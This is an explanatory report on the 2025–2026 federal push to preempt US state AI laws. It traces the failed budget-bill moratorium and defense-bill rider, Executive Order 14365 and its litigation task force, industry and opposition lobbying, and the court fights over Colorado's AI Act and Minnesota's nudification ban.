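# The 2025 federal push to override state AI laws: the defense bill, the executive order and California's SB 53

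## What is preemption, and how did the first attempt fail?

During 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the AI industry tried to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislatures had begun to write their own. The first attempt was a provision in that summer's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1. Republican leaders then tried to put similar language into the annual defense bill and gave up in early December. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. SB 53, California's statute on the most advanced AI models, is one of the laws such a push could reach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

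### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption without such a statement if nobody could obey both laws at once, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if the federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules. Both kinds of preemption require an existing federal law, whether a statute, a valid regulation under a statute or the Constitution itself, so a bill that has not passed cannot override state law.

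What Congress puts in place of state rules varies. A state may not set a vehicle-safety standard that differs from the federal one for the same aspect of a car's performance. The federal minimum wage, an example of what lawyers call floor preemption, overrides a lower state minimum but leaves a higher one in force.

A moratorium forbids states to make or enforce a class of laws for a fixed number of years. It need not set a federal rule in their place, so there may be no specific rule at any level of government during those years. A temporary moratorium can also become permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, but Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

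### What the states had passed

By July 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* in the libertarian magazine Reason. Many bills die in any legislature, so the number of proposals is a much weaker measure of state regulation than the number of laws, and both counts depend on the definition of an AI law.

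The laws in force mostly dealt with particular uses of AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects recording artists against imitations of their voices. In a June 26 speech against the moratorium, a senator said it would make existing state laws on political deepfakes, face recognition and algorithmic discrimination unenforceable (Congressional Record, 2025). Other laws covered automated decisions about jobs. Fisher Phillips, an employment-law firm, lists New York City's rule on bias audits and the notice and bias requirements in Illinois, along with Colorado's broader AI Act.

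No state yet had a law in force on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so for their developers the moratorium was about future laws. Newsom had vetoed California's first attempt at one, SB 1047, in 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reported that July that New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but the governor had not signed it, California senator Scott Wiener had just rewritten SB 53, and a Michigan bill had been introduced a few weeks earlier.

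### The budget-bill moratorium

The simplest version, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025), barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. This was preemption in the full sense because it bound every state, whether or not the state agreed. Legislatures could still pass AI laws, and the law firm DLA Piper noted that it was unclear whether states could, after the ten years ended, pursue breaches committed during them. The provision survived an attempt to strike it and passed the House with the rest of the bill.

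The Senate could not simply copy it. Most bills there need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, but a budget bill under the reconciliation procedure needs only a simple majority. (This one passed 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie.) Reconciliation bills must also obey the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A plain ban on state AI laws looked likely to fail that test.

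In his June 5 text, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore replaced the direct ban with a condition on federal funding. The text offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) grant program and made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI rules, Roll Call (2025) reported. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, approved the provision later that month. By then, "temporary pause" had replaced "moratorium", Axios (2025) reported. The pause still ran for ten years in the June 25 text, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation.

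A state could now keep enforcing its AI laws by refusing the money, but senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it held the whole $42 billion program hostage. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called this a $40 billion disagreement. The funding clauses of the later five-year version, which the Congressional Record prints in full, suggest why the two read the provision differently. One clause withholds only the new money from a state that does not comply. Another lets the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that has accepted any of the new money and then breaks the pause, without limiting the clawback to the new money. A state might thus have put a much larger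 broadband grant at risk by taking even a small share of the $500 million, though not if it took none.

Republicans as well as Democrats opposed the provision. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general came out against it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell. The Republican senator who mattered most was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and state laws on children's safety online. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing their laws on subjects including child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

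The Blackburn-Cruz compromise collapsed within about a day, largely over one phrase. Its exemption covered "generally applicable" laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, argued that this phrase undid the protection Blackburn had bargained for. A comma separates the phrase from the list of protected subjects, so a court would probably apply it to every item on the list. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design. Companies could probably have sued to block enforcement, so the question would have reached court quickly. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a defense of the deal by a free-market think tank, treated the new wording as a clarification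 of an existing exemption. Arnold and Bullock seem to be right, because the earlier text exempted generally applicable laws without the burden test. The compromise added examples to the exemption but also narrowed it.

News From The States reported that Blackburn called the language "unacceptable" late on Monday, and that Josh Hawley (Missouri), Jerry Moran (Kansas) and Ron Johnson (Wisconsin), all Republicans like her, were also likely to vote against the moratorium. An amendment to strike it needed only a majority, and Blackburn and those three would make 51 votes with the 47 members of the Democratic caucus.

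Cruz told the Senate that the deal had been about to pass, that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", and that the other side had backed out. He withdrew the compromise, said that many colleagues would rather not vote, and suggested adopting Blackburn's motion to strike by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. The motion passed 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, so the tally is poor evidence of how many senators opposed the idea. Once the provision had lost its majority, its supporters had little to gain from defending it on the record. The Congressional Record dates the vote June 30, when the sitting began, but the sitting ran past midnight, and the action log in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives July 1.

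The 99 senators struck the ten-year version of the moratorium. Fisher Phillips mistakenly wrote that they removed a five-year pause, already watered down from ten. The five-year text existed only in amendment No. 2602, which would have replaced section 40012 of the bill. Cruz withdrew that amendment before any vote, leaving section 40012 unchanged. The full text of Blackburn's amendment, No. 2814, was "Strike section 40012." The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists No. 2602 as withdrawn and No. 2814 as adopted, and Cantwell's release that night described a ten-year moratorium. The text was also still a condition on federal money. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, a report for the Associated Press, accurately described it as a proposal "to deter states from regulating" AI for a decade.

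### The patchwork argument and the reply

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty legislatures can write fifty different sets of rules, and that a company selling software nationally has to learn them all. Much of the cost, such as paying a lawyer to read a statute, is the same whatever the company's revenue, so it weighs most on small firms. Supporters also said that the delay helps China. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of internet and network companies, called a national AI framework "essential to winning America's AI race with China". Supporters also objected that a large state ends up setting the rules for the rest. Cruz complained on the Senate floor about people who wanted to use Democratic states' rules to impose "woke AI" on everyone.

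The claim about costs is plausible, but it came with little measurement. TechTarget, for instance, reported that businesses wanted uniformity to reduce their compliance burdens, but it gave no figure for those burdens. How far the claim holds for small firms depends on the kind of law. The frontier bills of 2025 would not have applied to them. New York's and Michigan's covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on training models, and California's covered those that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large companies could afford. But an employer can fall under laws on hiring tools just by buying ordinary recruiting software, so for those laws the argument about small firms is a serious one.

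State laws can also differ without conflicting. Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the three frontier bills as they stood in July 2025. All three would have made large developers publish their safety protocols. California's gave a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and New York's gave 72 hours, so a company that reported within 72 hours would have satisfied both. Only Michigan's required a yearly outside audit, and only New York's forbade releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe. A company could have obeyed all three bills by meeting the hardest requirement on each point, though it would have had to duplicate some paperwork. These were three unfinished bills of one type, so the comparison doesn't show whether the hundreds of others conflict. Still, Fisher Phillips suggested that employers handle hiring laws in much the same way, by finding the strictest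 rule that applies and considering whether to follow it everywhere, as companies already do with wage and privacy law. That approach would not work if the rules contradicted each other.

It does, however, concede the complaint about one state regulating the others. If companies standardize on the strictest rule, the state that wrote it has in effect set the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere had no say. Phillips-Robins and Singer reported that state legislators hoped for something like this. But to the extent that a company follows one state's rule everywhere, it faces something closer to one regime than fifty, and the argument from the number of state laws is much weaker.

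The argument about China is harder to test, because nobody can observe how the American AI industry would perform without state laws. It is also an argument for a national framework, which the budget bill did not contain.

The lack of federal protections was the main argument against the moratorium. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology, since it had not passed an online privacy law, the NO FAKES Act or the COPIED Act, the last two of which were meant to protect artists and other creators. She said the states had acted instead, and freezing their laws would leave people unprotected. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) argued that the moratorium would also damage public trust in AI.

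Blackburn overstated the record a little. Six weeks earlier Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, a bill by Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The R Street Institute also pointed out that, under the moratorium, consumer protection and civil rights statutes, product recalls and the common law of injury would still have applied to AI companies. It would still have been illegal for an employer to discriminate using an algorithm.

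Any state that took the money would have lost its AI-specific rules, such as requirements to audit a hiring tool before anyone sues or to tell applicants that a machine is scoring them. General law mostly acts after the harm, and a rejected applicant who does not know that software made the decision is unlikely to sue. The gap would have been wider for frontier models, because neither general law nor any federal AI statute required developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents.

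Few of the moratorium's opponents in Congress objected to preemption itself. Cantwell said after the vote that she wanted a federal framework. Sen. Marsha Blackburn argued in her office's statement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), that states must be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz disagreed over whether Congress should pass federal rules before ending the state ones.

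## Why did the defense-bill attempt fail, and who lobbied on each side?

After the July vote, Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry preemption. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that they were considering the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large tech companies, reprints the Punchbowl story. Trump backed the idea the next evening. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) quotes his post, in which he demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass a separate bill.

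David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the drive with Scalise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The effort lasted about two weeks. On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Negotiators released the final text without it on December 7, and early the next morning Trump announced that he would sign an executive order instead, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

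### What was in the provision?

Nobody published a text of the preemption proposal. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigned against the measure, complained that Scalise had not disclosed its scope or how long it would last. In ARI's statement, *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, MacKenzie also pointed out that neither the House nor the Senate version of the NDAA contained preemption. Leaders would have had to add it during the final negotiations between the chambers, after both had debated and passed their bills.

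Reports about the drafts disagree, possibly because they describe different drafts. A Bloomberg story carried in Insurance Journal, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), mentioned proposals that would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* described a proposal to override most state AI laws with no new federal framework. *AI Rulemaking Power Struggle Intensifies*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, mentioned talks on a narrower version that might have spared state laws on child safety and transparency. That version would have mattered a good deal to SB 53, which is largely a disclosure law, but without the wording it is impossible to say whether SB 53 would have survived.

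It is also unclear what the sponsors offered in return. Trump wrote that a federal standard could protect children, but he attached no bill. The explicit trade came later. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported in June that the White House was negotiating to pair preemption with bills on children's online safety and deepfakes, with Marsha Blackburn leading the talks.

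### Why a must-pass bill was attractive, and why it did not work

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. A member who dislikes one provision usually has to accept it or vote against the whole bill, including pay raises for troops. That makes the NDAA a good place for a measure that could not pass alone. The Byrd rule also does not apply to the NDAA, so the sponsors did not have to disguise a ban as a condition on broadband grants.

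But they gave up the ability to pass the provision with a simple majority, which the budget bill had allowed. Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* that the provision now needed support from both parties in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, seven short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

A must-pass bill also puts pressure on its managers, who need the bill more than they need any rider, and an opponent willing to vote no can use that. On November 20, Markey and Warren (2025), the two Democratic senators from Massachusetts, asked their colleagues to oppose any NDAA that included the moratorium and reminded them that Democrats had "direct control" over whether it became law. By December 1, Everett (2025) was reporting in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that congressional leaders would not let the AI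 dispute sink the defense bill. After that, the threat to block the bill had little force.

Republicans were divided as well. GovTech's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban* reported doubts among members of the committees that write the defense bill. Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia expected the moratorium to be "out" and did not want to remove state rules without a thoughtful framework to replace them. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said states handled local concerns well. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected on grounds of federalism, according to a report from The Hill reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed it, and DeSantis called it "a subsidy to Big Tech". Opposition from two prominent conservatives made it politically safer for Republican members of Congress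 to defy Trump. Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, had suggested that Trump's public endorsement, which was missing in July, might bring earlier opponents into line, but it mostly did not.

Scalise explained the failure by saying that preemption is a subject "you have to build a separate coalition on", PYMNTS reported. Such a coalition may have been possible. Punchbowl reported that moderate Democrats and some members of the California delegation were interested in a federal AI law that preempts the states, but would not accept a pause on state laws before a federal standard existed. Several conservative Republicans took the same view. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who promised to block the NDAA provision, said that preemption by an actual federal standard "would be one thing".

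Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that Scalise, Cruz and their industry backers had overplayed their hand by opening with a ban and no meaningful standard. That seems right about the politics, but leaders had only about two weeks. They could write a bare ban in that time, but it lacked the votes, and they did not have time to write a standard that might have won enough support. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a reposted news report, said that the package of federal AI bills being prepared by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the House AI Task Force would probably take months, if not years, to become law.

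### The companies, their money and Sacks

Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules, according to the Bloomberg story. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also supported a moratorium. S&P Global (2025) reported CCIA's estimate that a ten-year pause would be worth $600 billion to the federal government between 2026 and 2035, through cheaper procurement and higher tax revenue from an AI-driven boom in productivity. The argument against a patchwork of state laws had mostly lacked such figures, but the tax part of this estimate depends on how much state laws would slow that boom, which is disputed.

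The largest political fund on this side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single set of national rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. During the NDAA fight, the network began a $10 million campaign for national rules. Transformer noted that Trump endorsed preemption shortly after Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, visited the White House. The visit may have influenced Trump, but his AI Action Plan had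 already attacked "burdensome" state laws in July.

Meta set up its own super PACs to influence state politics. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state races that year. Preemption would have given Meta much less reason to spend that money, because state legislatures could not have regulated AI.

Sacks's own investments became an issue in the last days of the NDAA push. On November 30, 2025, The New York Times reported that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in AI-linked companies that his policies could benefit. Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger" and said that its anecdotes did not support its headline. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules. With holdings on this scale, he stood to gain from almost any policy that helped the AI industry, but that does not show that he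 adopted the policy for that reason. Many people without such investments shared his view of state regulation.

### The opponents

The coalition against the budget-bill moratorium quickly reassembled. According to MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, more than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, and unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers also sent letters. The National Conference of State Legislatures opposed any override of state AI laws, whether by statute or by executive action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked for floor preemption, writing on November 21 that a federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General (2025)).

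About 80 House Democrats signed a letter released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) on November 26. It cited harms such as scams, biased automated decisions and suicides that chatbots had allegedly encouraged. The Congressional Progressive Caucus formally opposed the provision after a supermajority of its members voted to do so. A letter from the Office of Rep. Ross (2025) on December 3, the day after Scalise's concession, warned that a moratorium might still appear in "another unrelated legislative vehicle" and wipe out state protections for women and girls against AI-enabled harassment.

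Transformer listed child-safety organizations, AI safety advocates, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders among the opponents, who agreed on little else. Because a blanket ban threatened every group's preferred state law at once, they could oppose it together without agreeing on what federal law should contain.

Anthropic was the main AI company to break with the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard, and the company endorsed SB 53 that September. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who heads ARI, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, as a rival to Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei later gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC network. Anthropic itself gave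 at least $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it go to elections. The condition restricts how that money is spent, but it can still free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's gift came after the NDAA fight, so it cannot explain the outcome.

### What voters wanted, and what the money bought

Opponents often cited a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults, and 79% of Republicans, favored maintaining rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9% chose the alternative, developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. The question did not mention the states, so someone who wanted one strict federal law and no state laws could have sided with the 80%. The survey is therefore much better evidence of opposition to a moratorium that replaces state rules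 with nothing than of opposition to preemption in general.

Both sides had a chance to spend on the 2026 congressional elections. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) has the headline result that the industries' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, but this is largely a result about crypto, because cryptocurrency groups account for about $170 million of the $250 million.

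The biggest AI contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such spending as a way to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent, but he lost. (Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the two networks' combined spending somewhat lower, at $21.3 million.) The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing an ally of the industry.

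Both networks were cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where a win is little evidence that the money helped. Its largest spending on a competitive race supported Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate contest, who lost to a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado who lost, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a candidate who went on to lose in November.

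Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centers helped them, which makes it hard to isolate what either network achieved. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some state legislators may have decided not to sponsor AI bills after seeing $8 million spent against Bores, an effect that would not appear in election results.

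### Who is trying to capture whom?

Regulatory capture happens when the government's rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. An industry can achieve this by getting rid of rules it dislikes, as critics of the NDAA provision accused the AI industry of doing. Its largest firms can also achieve it by supporting rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot, as Sacks has accused Anthropic of doing.

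In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the states' enthusiasm for regulation. A month later a similar phrase appeared in the leaked draft of Trump's executive order, which blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as California's and Colorado's, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

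Sacks made the charge again after Amodei proposed federal legislation on November 30, 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. Sacks replied with a sound economic argument that these requirements impose fixed costs, which a big lab with a single family of models can absorb, and that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

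Whether the plan amounts to capture depends on which firms the law would cover. Amodei addressed it to frontier labs, and a law limited to them would not burden a company adapting a small model for its own use. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those anyone can download and modify. That is a reason to regulate small models, but the more of them a law covers, the stronger Sacks's argument becomes. A draft from Anthropic that set the threshold low enough to cover startups, or that required practices Anthropic already follows and its rivals do not, would be good evidence for his charge. A fall in the number of new AI companies in states with such laws would also help his case. SB 53 is a poor example for him because its computing threshold exempts nearly everyone except the largest developers.

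The best test of the charge against the rest of the industry would be how companies respond to a strict federal standard. Companies that only want uniform rules should accept one in exchange for preemption, while those that want no rules will oppose it. The NDAA episode was only a weak test because no strict standard was on offer. Leamer endorsed a broader federal framework toward the end, when the ban was already failing, and Transformer took this as a sign of how much more the industry would have to concede. Comparing drafts of the provision with any language the companies sent to Congress could show who wrote it, but none of that material is public.

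The two charges can also both be true, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive were each paying to influence Congress. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, called Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

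## What does the executive order do, and can it override state law?

Executive Order 14365 instructs federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants from them and prepare federal rules that might override state laws. The order does not void any state law itself, so every state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state changes it. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the order cannot preempt state law by itself because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized. The order also requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", so it gives them no new powers.

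### From the leaked draft to the signed order

A six-page draft of the order began circulating on November 19, 2025, while Republican leaders were still trying to put preemption into the defense bill. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) described a litigation unit, a list of objectionable state laws, a condition on broadband money and tasks for two federal commissions. All of these are in the final version, with few changes.

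The framing changed more. The draft criticized recent laws in California and Colorado. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names only Colorado's and omits the line about a "regulatory capture strategy". It also says that a national framework will protect children and respect copyright, and it lists subjects that federal legislation should leave to the states. Neither Hendrix nor the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), mentions such a list in the draft. The additions address some of the objections that had defeated the July moratorium.

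### Lawsuits and the dormant Commerce Clause

Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The order suggests that the task force argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful". The preemption argument has a weakness, because the order itself says no national standard exists yet.

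The commerce argument does not depend on a federal standard. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that this limits the states even when Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses is almost always invalid. Courts uphold a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test the Supreme Court set in Pike v. Bruce Church (1970).

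Businesses also used to argue that a state law was always or almost always invalid if its practical effect was to control conduct in other states. The order makes a similar complaint about state AI laws. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the businesses' argument in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere, but the justices held that this was not enough to invalidate it.

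The justices divided over the Pike balancing test. Five rejected the producers' claim, some because they thought the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and some because they thought judges had no way to weigh a farmer's costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. The other four would have let the claim go ahead. The test therefore still applies, but a challenger has to prove a substantial burden and then persuade a judge to weigh it against benefits of a different kind.

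Most state AI laws are hard to challenge for burdening interstate commerce. Few of them favor local developers, as Ropes & Gray points out, and a company can often change what it offers in one state without changing the product elsewhere. Courts have accepted that reasoning for state laws on internet content. It applies well to a law that requires a notice to job applicants in Denver, but less well to one that would force a developer to retrain a model, because hardly anyone would train a separate large model for one state. A challenger could use that argument, but would need evidence that a filter or different instructions could not satisfy the law.

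### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the law most exposed to a federal challenge. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law covered both deliberate discrimination and unintended disparities between groups, but exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

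xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), it argued that the act was unconstitutionally vague and compelled it to alter what its chatbot, Grok, says, in violation of the First Amendment. It also made both commerce arguments. The act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and xAI said it might have to retrain its models nationwide.

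The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Its complaint relied entirely on the Equal Protection Clause and left out the commerce arguments that the order recommends. The department said in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities while allowing some discrimination in the name of diversity. It argued in the complaint that a company can remove a statistical disparity only by taking race or sex into account, which means discriminating against somebody else when jobs or university places are limited.

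The equal-protection claim was a sensible choice because it needs no federal AI statute and Ross has no bearing on it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 also lets the government join such a case once the attorney general certifies its public importance. But the argument is open to challenge. A company can sometimes reduce a disparity without classifying anyone by race, for example by dropping an irrelevant input such as a postal code. Congress also wrote liability for unintended disparities into federal employment law in 1991, so a broad win for the department could endanger that law too. And the theory applies only to laws about discrimination, so it can't be used against a law that requires a safety plan or an incident report.

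No court ruled on any of this. On the day the department intervened, the parties asked to pause the case, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had yet to request. The parties explained in their joint motion, which StateScoop (2026) quotes, that legislators might soon replace the act. A magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27. The law firm McDermott wrote in *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) that the judge had blocked the state from enforcing the act, which is misleading because the state had asked for the pause.

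Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, repealing the Colorado AI Act before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the rewrite may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

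### Did the lawsuits cause the rewrite?

Colorado began revising its AI act before the executive order and xAI's lawsuit, so they probably didn't cause most of the changes. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser both asked legislators to delay the act, and that August a special session moved its start from February to June 2026. Polis convened a new working group on the law in October 2025, two months before the order. The group published its replacement on March 17, 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued. That draft had already removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity, according to Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, another law firm's account, attributes the new statute to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses.

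The National Law Review attributes the replacement effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The order may have contributed to that pressure, since it singled out Colorado three months before the working group published its draft. The lawsuits came too late to shape the draft, but they may have helped it pass. Earlier attempts to amend the act had failed, but legislators introduced this bill on May 1 and passed it within two weeks, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel (2026). Defenders of the old act had less reason to hold out for a law that a judge might strike down. They also had little time left, because the session ended in mid-May and the act was due to take effect on June 30. Without the lawsuits, Colorado would probably have passed something similar, perhaps by a smaller margin.

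### Minnesota, and the end of a separate task force

The Justice Department also supported xAI in Minnesota, which had banned "nudification" tools that generate realistic images of a person's intimate parts. In August the department invoked the order in a statement of interest, a brief the government files when it is not a party to a case. The department objected that Minnesota defines an intimate part more broadly than federal law does, and that the state's definition would cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

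On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called this a defeat for the Justice Department as well, but the defeat was narrow. AI Challenge Watch's page tracking the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), shows that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, and xAI has appealed.

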